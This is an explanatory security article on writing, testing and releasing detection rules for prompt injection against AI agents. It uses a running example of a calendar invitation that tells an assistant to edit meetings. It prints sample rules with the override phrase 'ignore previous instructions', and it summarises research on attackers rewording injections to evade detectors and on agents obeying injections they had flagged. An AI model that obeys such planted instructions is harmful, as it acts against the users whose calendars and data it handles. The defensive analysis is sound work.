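NOVA is an open-source rule format and detection engine that the security researcher Thomas Roccia, known online as fr0gger, began publishing in March 2025. Its syntax imitates YARA, a language for describing malware. As fr0gger's *NOVA* explains, a rule can search for words or text patterns, compare the meaning of a text with a sample sentence, and put a question to a language model. A final condition says which of these tests must match. Here is a harmless rule for the cake pattern:

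```
rule InvitationInstructsAssistant
{
    meta:
        description = "Invitation tells an AI assistant to edit the calendar"
        severity = "medium"

    keywords:
        $payload = "rename Friday's meeting to Bring cake"
        $pattern = /assistant.{0,100}(rename|move|delete)/i

    semantics:
        $meaning = "tell an AI assistant to change calendar events" (0.6)

    llm:
        $judge = "Does this text tell the reader's software to act?" (0.7)

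    condition:
        keywords.$pattern
}
```

The pattern under "keywords" matches the word "assistant" if "rename", "move" or "delete" appears within the next 100 characters. The numbers in brackets are thresholds, and a lower threshold for similarity of meaning allows looser matches.

Changing only the condition makes the rule narrower or broader. The counts below are hypothetical and describe an office that receives 10,000 outside invitations, 10 of which contain differently worded versions of the attack.

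| Condition | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | A harmless invitation it might flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `keywords.$payload` | 1 of 10 | 0 | 100% | A security newsletter that quotes the attack |
| `keywords.$pattern` | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% | "Demo: can our assistant move meetings?" |
| `semantics.$meaning or llm.$judge` | 9 of 10 | 200 | 4% | "Set your calendar to send a reminder the day before" |

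The first version misses a request to bring biscuits. The second catches that but misses requests in Portuguese. The third should catch both, but it also flags many people who are only being organised. An office could block invitations that match the second version and require confirmation before the assistant acts on those that match the third, since an unnecessary click does less harm than a lost invitation.

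A rule can also miss paraphrased attacks if its condition requires a keyword in addition to its more flexible tests. David Greenwood of dogesec, a threat-intelligence company, argues that NOVA rules still work when attackers paraphrase. But one of the rules he reproduces, for prompts that request remote-control malware, requires the word "socket" as well as either a match on meaning or a positive result from a language model. An attacker who describes the same program without that word gets past the rule. Requiring the keyword does avoid running a model on every text, and it prevents some false alarms.

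Rules that rely on a model's judgement also need to specify what the model should ignore. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes rules written entirely in ordinary language, each with a definition, warning signs and exceptions. The exceptions matter because model-based auditors mainly fail by reporting too much. For the cake rule, a useful exception would be "ignore requests addressed to the people attending".

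### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is both a rule format and a collection of more than 400 rules. Each rule is a YAML file, a plain-text list of named fields. According to *agent-threat-rules*, the project's description of its software, the fields include a permanent ID, a severity, the kind of material to scan, the part to inspect, the pattern to match, and examples that should and shouldn't trigger the rule. An engine must not apply a rule for skill files to live traffic between an agent and its tools, or a rule for that traffic to skill files.

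The project's sample rule matches "ignore previous instructions", with an optional "all" before "previous", so it misses "ignore the previous instructions". The sample is only an illustration, but it shows how literal a text pattern is.

Anyone can run a rule's built-in examples after an edit to check whether it still behaves as intended. An experimental rule needs at least one attack and one harmless example, and a stable rule needs at least five of each. This is a low standard, because a rule that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary text would still pass five randomly chosen harmless examples 59% of the time (0.9^5). Authors can make the test stricter by choosing harmless texts that closely resemble the attack, such as the invitation to a demo.

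### From a reported pattern to a working rule

Someone writing a rule for the cake pattern starts with a sample, usually the finder's payload, and works out which parts the attack needs. The attacker can change the cake and Friday, but has to request an edit and probably has to make the assistant treat the request as its own job.

The author then writes new versions of the attack, sets some aside, and tests the draft on those and on ordinary invitations. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google's version of this process. After staff triage a new attack, a generator produces variants, which the team splits into one set for training detectors and another for testing them. Google can block an urgent attack with a text pattern while it retrains its slower model-based defences. It measures a new defence's effect by attacking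 products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off.

Tests on ordinary text matter because people often write about prompt injection without attempting it. When Google searched an archive of the public web for well-known injection phrases, most matches came from harmless material such as research papers and security blogs. Google therefore had Gemini assess the matches and people review the results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 31,206 pattern matches, of which 15,387 were confirmed as injections, so about half were false alarms.

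ATR lets anyone propose a rule by describing an attack and giving one example payload. A bot turns the proposal into a draft, someone writes the pattern, and the project reviews it. Each proposal is a public GitHub issue, so a finder under an embargo shouldn't submit one. Agent Threat Rules says every rule must pass automated validation and a test for false alarms before release, and that it adds two to five rules in an active week.

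New detection rules can be released very quickly. By ATR's account, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed four tests on May 11, 2026, based on flaws that Microsoft had published four days earlier. ATR released two new rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later, and they caught two of the four. That protection is useful, but a customer who saw only the announcement might assume that the rules covered everything.

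The person writing a detection rule doesn't always have the payload. In SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), Roccia wrote NOVA rules from an Anthropic report on misuse of Claude that described the attackers' activities but left out their prompts. He guessed what the prompts might have been, with help from AI models, and wrote rules to match. A finder who withholds a payload can therefore still help defenders by describing the attack. But rules tested only on guesses may miss the real payload, so it would be better for the finder to test the draft rules against it privately and report only which versions they missed.

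Customers still have to install the finished rule and choose what happens when it matches. They could first have it only record alerts for a week, then review the results. Settings can also disable a rule without anyone noticing. The ADK plugin blocks only high-severity matches by default, so it would let through anything that matched only a medium-severity rule.

### Indicators of prompt compromise

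Security teams have long exchanged indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as a malicious file's hash or the address of an attacker's server. Roccia proposed an equivalent for language models, called indicators of prompt compromise. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his four categories:

- attempts to manipulate the model, such as hidden instructions;
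- misuse of its normal abilities, for example to write malware;
- suspicious forms of text, such as reused templates or disguised characters;
- abnormal outputs, such as a leaked password.

The cake invitation belongs in the first category. The fourth category may be the most useful against a new pattern, because a defender can recognise a password in the output without knowing how the attacker got it there.

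These indicators are harder to use than older ones because the same text can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. The cake invitation, for example, does nothing to an assistant that can't edit calendars. In an earlier post, dogesec also points out that companies rarely keep prompts as carefully as other security records.

Many teams exchange indicators using STIX, a standard format for describing threats and the links between them. Greenwood proposes storing the prompt and the judgement that it is malicious as separate objects, so that analysts can revise the judgement without altering the prompt. He first used STIX's own matching language, which in his example could find only an exact copy of the prompt. He later put a complete NOVA rule in the indicator instead. Organisations can then share the rule through STIX, but the recipient needs NOVA to run it.

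Greenwood's bundle includes the full text of the prompt, so anyone sharing a rule for an unpublished pattern would have to leave out the object that contains it. He also fills STIX's confidence field with the average user rating from PromptIntel, Roccia's catalogue of malicious prompts. His sample prompt has no ratings, so its average is 0 and its confidence would be 0 too, which a recipient could easily mistake for an analyst's opinion.

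### Who uses the rules

Some organisations' own pages confirm that they support the formats. Google's ADK documentation covers the ATR plugin but doesn't show how many developers use it. InnerWarden's *ATR* is a separate collection of 71 rules with its own engine. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, part of a financial-industry guide to governing AI, lists three rules as references, which isn't evidence that any bank runs them. The code of *skill-veil-core*, another security scanner, supports reading NOVA's rules.

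ATR's largest claims of adoption involve Microsoft, Cisco, the threat-sharing project MISP and Gen Digital, the owner of Norton. These claims come from ATR's own list of adopters, which cites code changes that each project accepted. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* repeats them and notes that adopters add themselves to the list without prior approval. An accepted change is decent evidence that the rules are in a project's code, but little evidence of how many customers have switched them on. One package registry showed 633 downloads of ATR in a week, though automated systems often account for some downloads.

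### Recall and false alarms

Judging a rule requires both its recall, the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags. ATR's best-known figure is 98.0% recall on 650 jailbreaks that garak, Nvidia's tool for testing language models, uses as examples of real attacks. Jailbreaks come from the user, so this figure is weak evidence of how well ATR catches instructions hidden in an invitation. The set also contains no harmless texts, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate. ATR lists that rate as 0.0%, but explains that it records 0 in such cases.

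Two smaller studies tested detectors on documents as well as attacks. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) covers systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) used 50 artificial business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased attacks. Chen's team ran its test on 18,350 versions of web pages, half of which contained an injection. The recall figures for that test follow from its published accuracy and false-positive rates.

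| Detector | Test material | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR | 650 jailbreaks from garak | 98.0% | Not measured |
| ATR | 3,475 attacks of every kind in garak | 38.5% | Not measured |
| ATR | 4,780 attacks from the HackAPrompt contest | 66.0% | Not measured |
| ATR | 4,360 attacks from two academic collections | 0.0% | Not measured |
| ATR | 498 skill files, in ATR's own test | 100% | 0.2% |
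| Text patterns | Retrieved documents | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Protect AI's classifier | Retrieved documents | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | Retrieved documents | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Combined engine in *Beyond Pattern Matching* | 50 business documents | 73.3% | 10.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small trained detector | Web pages in HTML | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a detection prompt | Web pages in HTML | 96.5% | 14.3% |

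The rows come from tests on different material, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Prompt-Guard caught 90% of attacks partly by flagging most of the harmless documents, which is why recall should be reported with the false-positive rate. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports 14.1% recall for 75 hand-written text patterns, with 99.2% of alerts correct. These figures must come from a larger set than the 524 cases that the paper describes, which include 248 attacks. On that set, the patterns would have caught about 35 attacks, and one false alarm would have reduced the share of correct alerts from 100% to 97%. It is still plausible that narrow patterns rarely match but are usually right when they do.

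False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. If q is the share of pages that contain an attack, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

Share of alerts that are real = (r × q) ÷ (r × q + f × (1 − q))

Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection. Out of a million pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 980 of the 1,000 attacks and raise 13,500 false alarms, so about one alert in 15 would be real. With GPT-6 Astra, about one alert in 150 would be real. The clean pages in this test were attacked pages with the injection removed, so the false-alarm rate might be different in ordinary browsing.

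Security teams may get the most false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors and tested them on harmless texts about security. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of correct alerts and has a maximum of 1, but it still flagged about a third of these texts. Changing the threshold didn't let any of the three detectors keep its F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless texts from public collections. A vendor that filters its email with such a detector could block a finder's report of the cake invitation.

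### Attackers who rewrite their attacks

High recall on known attacks shows that a detector recognises those attacks, or others very like them. The academic collections that ATR scored 0% on contain paraphrased attacks. ATR's maintainer, Adam Lin, told Help Net Security that every rule in that evaluation had passed its own tests. The engine in *Beyond Pattern Matching* scored an F1 of 1 in its original test. On the new documents, it caught all 18 attacks that involved stealing data, changing the model's role or misusing tools, but only one of the six that tried to extract the system prompt.

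Test sets can also contain accidental clues about which inputs are attacks. The first *AgentTrust* system had four rules that matched invented addresses such as evil.com, which appear in benchmarks but seldom in real attacks. Its developers left these rules out of the version for customers. A trained detector can learn similar clues without anyone noticing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which detectors scored several points better on a familiar collection than on one left out of training, and several commercial products failed on indirect attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) treats failure on unfamiliar text as a separate problem from deliberate evasion, because it can happen even when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

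The second problem is that a determined attacker can keep revising an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Their automated attacker proposed texts, scored the results and revised the best attempts. Four of the defences were separate detectors, and the attacker could also see their decisions and confidence scores.

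The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office procedures, so a detector could not have blocked them without flagging more legitimate messages. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every defence.

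Nasr's team deliberately made the test hard, giving the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Someone attacking a hosted assistant may never see a detector's confidence score, but anyone can download several of these detectors, or a public set of rules, and practise against them on their own computer.

Chen's team measured something closer to the cake attack. They tried injections from real websites on seven agents and let an automated attacker revise each one for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After revision, the rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something, as the cake invitation does, worked less often than those that only had to alter an answer, and succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5.

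Repeated attempts also help an attacker get past a rule with excellent recall. If the rule independently caught each new version 98% of the time, an attacker who tried 50 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, although the agent would still have to obey it. This is why Willison considers a filter that stops 99% of attacks practically worthless against a determined attacker. Nasr's team considers detectors worthwhile if the vendor also limits what a hijacked agent can do, because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

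The harness also has to act on an alert, because a model that can recognise an attack may still obey it. Chen's team asked models to classify pages and separately gave them tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to look for attacks. A harness that ran the check first and stopped at every alert would have prevented those failures. With Sonnet 5 reading Markdown, it would also have stopped work on 21% of the clean pages.

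## Whether to publish a detection rule before, with or after the details

Suppose a security firm has a tested rule for the cake invitation, but the calendar vendor needs another six weeks to add its confirmation step. If the firm publishes the rule today, offices that install it can stop some of the invitations. But attackers already using the method can learn from the rule which words to avoid, and people who had never thought of planting instructions in an invitation can learn that it works.

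How much attackers learn from a published rule depends on which part of the attack it describes. A rule that matches the finder's exact sentence contains the payload. One that looks for "assistant" followed by "rename" in an invitation reveals the route and the general method. But a rule for tool calls could hold back any calendar edit that follows a question about the schedule. That rule would reveal that assistants can edit calendars, which the vendor presumably advertises, but not that the attack arrives in an invitation.

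A firm that wants to publish early should look for a rule of this last kind, even one that causes more false alarms, but it won't always find one. For example, a rule that caught ShadowLeak by checking for personal details in the web addresses an agent opens would have revealed what OpenAI had failed to restrict.

### Four ways to release a rule

| Option | Who can read the rule | Main benefit | Main risk |
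|---|---|---|---|
| Private release to selected defenders | A few vendors and security firms, under confidentiality terms | Their customers get protection while most attackers know nothing | A recipient leaks it, and everyone else stays exposed |
| Public release before a fix | Everyone | Any customer can install it at once | Attackers learn the pattern while the product is still vulnerable |
| Release with the advisory | Everyone, once a fix exists | Customers who can't update yet have some protection | Other vendors may not have fixed their own products |
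| Delayed release | Everyone, some weeks after the fix | Slow updaters get more time | Defenders can't easily spot attacks in the meantime |

Private release is easiest when the vendor hosts the agent and can run the rule on its own servers without sharing it. Attackers can still test variants of an attack on their own accounts to see which get through, but they have to think of the pattern first. When customers run the agent themselves, the vendor has to give the rule to them or to security firms, and any recipient might leak it.

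Publishing a detection rule before a fix makes most sense when attackers already use the pattern, because they have less to learn from it. It is also the only way to reach customers nobody can list, such as the projects that copied Anthropic's unsafe example workflow.

For a flaw in one product, releasing the rule with the advisory is a sensible default. The patch already gives attackers clues, and customers who can't update that day can install the rule in the meantime. But when a pattern affects several products, the fixes come out on different dates. Anthropic's repair for "Comment and Control" appeared in its code 75 days before GitHub received a report. A public rule released with that repair would have come out before GitHub's customers had a fix.

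Delaying the rule helps only if the advisory reveals little about the attack. GitLab's record described the circumstances of its agent flaw only as "certain conditions", and a detailed rule published the same day would have revealed what the record left out. But VulDB's record for DeepSeek-Reasonix linked to an exploit, so attackers didn't need a rule to learn the attack, and withholding one would only have hurt defenders.

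### An illustrative model

A simple model shows what the choice between publishing early and waiting depends on. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Before anyone publishes, attackers who already know the pattern carry out *a* successful attacks a day. After publication, attackers make *b* attempts a day that would succeed if no rule stopped them. The rule protects a share *c* of deployments, and has recall *r* against attacks that people have rewritten after reading it. It therefore stops a share c × r of the attempts, and early publication reduces harm before the fix only if:

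b × (1 − c × r) < a

Suppose b is 5, c is 0.6 and r is 0.5. The left side is then 5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 3.5 successful attacks a day. If a is 1, publishing the rule multiplies the harm by 3.5. If publication attracts no new attackers, so that a is also 5, it cuts the harm by 30%.

The same condition requires c × r to be greater than 1 − a ÷ b, which is 0.8 when a is 1 and b is 5. If a rule is installed on 60% of deployments, c × r can't exceed 0.6 even with perfect recall, so delaying the rule a week to improve its wording would be pointless. The firm would need more customers to install it.

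Now suppose the firm shares the rule privately with defenders who protect 30% of deployments. Attackers haven't read it, so its recall is higher, at 0.9. If nobody leaks it, 0.73 × a attacks succeed each day. If it leaks immediately, attackers behave as they would after a public release, and 5 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or 4.25, succeed. With a leak probability of L, the expected number is:

(1 − L) × 0.73 × a + L × 4.25

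| Successful attacks a day before the fix | If a = 1 | If a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Public release | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Private release, no leak | 0.73 | 3.65 |
| Private release, 5% chance of a leak | 0.91 | 3.68 |
| Private release, 10% chance of a leak | 1.08 | 3.71 |

When a is 1, private release is better than silence if the chance of a leak is 5% and worse if it is 10%. The two are equal at about 7.7%, and nobody can estimate the chance that a group of companies will leak that precisely. When a is 5, public release is better than private release even if nobody leaks, because it reaches twice as many deployments.

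Each additional recipient also raises the risk of a leak. If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 4.9% with ten partners and 9.5% with twenty. Adding ten partners who bring no new customers would therefore turn a helpful release into a harmful one. But if the extra ten doubled coverage to 60%, the expected number would fall to about 0.75, and inviting them would be worthwhile. The firm should give the rule only to partners who can use it to protect people.

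In the model, a leak is immediate and goes unnoticed. A firm that discovered a leak could publish the rule at once, which would reduce the 4.25 to 3.5.

### When no full fix is coming

The inequality compares harm before the fix. Michael Bargury argues for publishing injections straight away because, he claims, vendors can't fix them. Without a fix, the comparison has no end date. The decision then depends on whether people can protect themselves once they know about an injection.

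Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publication leads to 3.5 successful attacks a day for the first 30 days and 0.5 a day after that, because customers have by then removed permissions or switched on confirmations. If everyone stays silent, the rate stays at 1 a day.

| Full fix arrives on | Total attacks if the rule stays private | Total if the firm publishes it on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 30 | 105 |
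| Day 81, as with ZombieAgent | 81 | 131 |
| Day 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Never, counted over a year | 365 | 273 |

Silence does less harm than publication if the vendor will have a fix within six months, and more if it won't. This result depends heavily on customers doing more than installing the rule. If they don't, the number stays at 3.5 and publication never becomes the less harmful choice. Someone who publishes a rule for an unfixable pattern should therefore also tell customers which permission to remove, because removing it will probably protect them for longer than the rule.

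The table also makes silence look better than it is, because it keeps the number of secret attacks constant. Other people may find the pattern during the year, and some of them will use it.

### What happened to attacks on ordinary software

Publishing a flaw makes more attackers aware of it and also prompts users to protect themselves. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang modeled both effects in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006). They concluded that theory alone couldn't determine which was larger, so they counted attacks.

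One study used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them was suspect. It recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and used public detection rules to match the traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. Attacks on unpublished flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. When a vendor patched an unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. That jump supports releasing a detection rule with the patch, since attackers seem to learn from the patch anyway.

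The study used fourteen decoys, which can't show much about attackers who pick their victims. The number of secret flaws also fell from 38 to 5 during the study as flaws became public, so the results for secret flaws depend on few cases.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws, then searched old download records for any that had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that had been attacked before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been attacked that early. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

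After publication, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. In the model, if attacks double, early publication helps only when c × r exceeds 0.5, which a good rule might achieve. If attacks increase 100,000-fold, the rule would have to be practically perfect and run on every machine.

The upper figure is a poor measure of publication's effect. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before publication and antivirus detections afterwards, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. They also had no similar flaws that stayed secret to compare against, and attacks on some of the 18 might have grown anyway. The researchers point out that users of antivirus software may also be more careful than other people. Still, criminals do follow publications. Excluding the 18, attacks on 42% of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 and later exploited began within 30 days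 of disclosure.

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied a choice closer to the one a finder faces. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that finders published immediately with flaws that they first reported privately. They write on the LSE's business blog that attacks on the immediately published flaws started sooner and spread to more firms, but also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. They think attackers gave up earlier because defenders had countermeasures in place earlier.

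An earlier version, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), gives a slightly lower total for immediate disclosure. Finders chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Neither version isolates the effect of publishing a rule while withholding everything else.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that immediate disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, possibly because security staff had too much to deal with. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. If that relationship still holds, this is a bad time to publish early.

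There is also some evidence on private release. The Zero Day Initiative and similar companies use the flaws they buy to build filters for their own customers before the details are public. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey studied the effect of such markets using the same kind of alerts from 2006 and 2007. Flaws that passed through the market were less likely to be attacked, and the attacks were fewer and spread less. The researchers also considered the possibility that private markets become more valuable to subscribers by making everyone else less safe.

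At the other extreme, someone known as Nightmare Eclipse published demonstration attacks for six unpatched Microsoft flaws in spring 2026. CISA soon added three of the flaws to its catalogue of flaws under attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher*. This is roughly the worst case for an early release, because attackers got working code, which is usually more useful to them than a detection rule. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* reports that Microsoft condemned the releases but credited two other researchers with finding one of the six flaws. Other people therefore knew about at least one of them.

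### Microsoft's early-sharing programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies private details of flaws since 2008. Microsoft sends them guidance before its monthly update so they can have protections ready when attackers start studying the patches. Some partners also get demonstration code.

Microsoft now has four tiers:

| Tier | Access before the monthly update | Who qualifies |
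|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies whose national law requires them to report flaws, among others |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such legal duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners who share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted partners who test the guidance |

The programme's other conditions fit the model. Partners sign a confidentiality agreement, which is meant to keep L low. They must also build their own protections, and their products must block attacks, not just raise alerts. Ten days after each update they give feedback on the guidance, and after 30 days they report which flaws they covered and what their protections detected. Microsoft can therefore remove a partner who raises the risk of a leak without protecting anyone. A similar programme for agents could use these reports to estimate c and r, which nobody seems to know for injection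 rules.

The events of July 2025 show how hard it can be to tell whether a private release has leaked. In May, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa of the Vietnamese firm Viettel demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at a contest in Berlin. Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit the flaw on July 7, the day before that month's update. The patch was incomplete, and a worldwide spying campaign followed. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) gives the dates, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) first reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP.

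Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to build the attacks. He couldn't identify a company, but thought it reasonable to suspect one in China, where many of the attempts originated. The timing suggests a leak, but someone could have found the flaw independently, as it had been public knowledge since the contest in May that SharePoint had a serious one. The finder and the contest's organisers also knew the details before MAPP's members did.

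In August, Microsoft reduced some Chinese companies' access to its early warning system for cyber threats (Reuters, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*). Firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would get general written descriptions instead of demonstration code (Paganini (2025), *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). The change makes sense whether or not anyone leaked in July, because such a law obliges a partner to pass the information on. Microsoft had confirmed an earlier breach by Hangzhou DPTech Technologies and expelled the company (*MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure*).

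Microsoft shares details before every monthly update, and in 17 years there has been one confirmed breach and one suspected one. That is a low rate, but the harm from a single leak can outweigh the benefit of many releases if the product is as widely used as SharePoint. The count also excludes any leaks that nobody noticed.

Six hours' notice would be of limited use for a new injection pattern, because someone still has to write a rule and test it for false alarms. MAPP also follows Microsoft's monthly updates, while a vendor can fix a hosted assistant on any day. A programme for agents would need its own schedule, perhaps giving partners a finished rule and a harmless test a few days before the vendor's fix.

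### How far this applies to agents

Attackers already use prompt injection outside the laboratory. The attack on Cline's repository in February 2026 is the clearest case described so far. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found thousands of planted instructions. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against agents.

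These reports don't give a value for *a*. A planted instruction may never reach an agent with useful permissions, and an agent that reads it may ignore it. In Chen's tests, injections from real websites rarely worked until an automated attacker revised them. For familiar patterns, *a* is therefore above zero and may be fairly low. For a pattern that one finder has just discovered, it could easily be zero, which would make any early public release harmful in the model. The vendor's logs are the best evidence for the value of *a*.

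Publication may increase attacks on agents faster than it did in the older studies. In 2006 an attacker usually had to write code for a newly published flaw or wait for someone else to write it, whereas the cake trick takes one sentence. That difference is shrinking because AI now helps with conventional attacks too. Lbath and colleagues describe a model that used public patches to write working browser attacks within hours, but they found no matching change in recorded attacks. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA's catalogue leaves out attacks that nobody detected or reported, and flaws in AI agents probably make up little of it.

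Rules for injections are also likely to have lower recall, which makes r smaller. An attack on a conventional flaw usually has to trigger the same faulty code, so a rule can look for something fixed, whereas an attacker can reword an injection freely. Rewording would also make the older studies hard to repeat. Arora's team recognised attacks by their signatures, and Bilge and Dumitras traced particular files. A team that counted injections in either way would miss the reworded ones, and might conclude that attacks had fallen after publication when attackers had only changed their wording.

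Ransbotham and Mitra's explanation for why attacks ended sooner may not apply to AI agents either. Defenders of ordinary software could install a patch that stopped the attack from working. If an agent's vendor never fixes the underlying weakness, attackers have less reason to stop.

The vendor of a hosted agent can apply a rule to every customer at once, which makes c equal to 1. Installed software updates much more slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, and manual updates took 41 days. Rules should spread faster than patches because they rarely break anything, but the model's 60% coverage would still be optimistic for the first day.

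Keeping a flaw secret may also be getting harder. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. If injection patterns become as hard to keep secret, a finder who waits can no longer assume that *a* is close to zero.

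### Rule projects and embargoes

Agent Threat Rules advertises a response to new attacks in under an hour, but elsewhere its website gives the speed as "hours". The slower figure fits better with the two rules that the project released in May, a little over two hours after a proposal. Microsoft had already published the flaws those rules address.

Publishing a rule quickly suits an attack that criminals already use, but ATR proposes and reviews rules in public, which conflicts with an embargo. If Radware had sent ZombieAgent to ATR on the day it told OpenAI, and ATR had produced a rule within an hour, the pattern would have been public for almost all of the 81 days before the fix. ATR's website explains how to contribute a rule, but not how to handle a pattern that the vendor hasn't fixed. A finder in that position should ask the maintainers for a private way to submit the rule, without describing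 the attack, and submit nothing until they offer one.

ATR is just as open about bypasses, asking anyone who gets past a rule to file an issue and calling this the most valuable contribution. Public reports probably improve the rules faster than private ones would. But until someone fixes the rule, attackers can read the issue and use the bypass against every customer who relies on it.

The problem comes up less often with NOVA, because a vendor can write a rule in its format and run it without telling the project or anyone else. The finder needs to be more careful, because giving a security firm a rule for an unpublished flaw would surely break the secrecy requirement in Anthropic's bounty terms, even under a confidentiality agreement. Google's terms are less strict. Microsoft requires MAPP members to follow coordinated disclosure at all times, so a member that receives a pattern early can't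 add a rule for it to a public collection before the update.

A finder under embargo can still write the rule in ATR's format, test it on their own computer and show it to the vendor, then submit it when the advisory appears. The one-hour process would then help defenders, who would have a rule on the day attackers learned about the flaw.

Customers might still wait longer than that. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit copies new rules from Agent Threat Rules once a week, so a new rule would take an average of three and a half days, and up to seven, to reach it. Newly published flaws have typically taken about as long to appear in CISA's catalogue, when they appear there at all. A project that wants its one-hour rules to reach customers quickly would do better to arrange daily or immediate updates than to write the rules faster.
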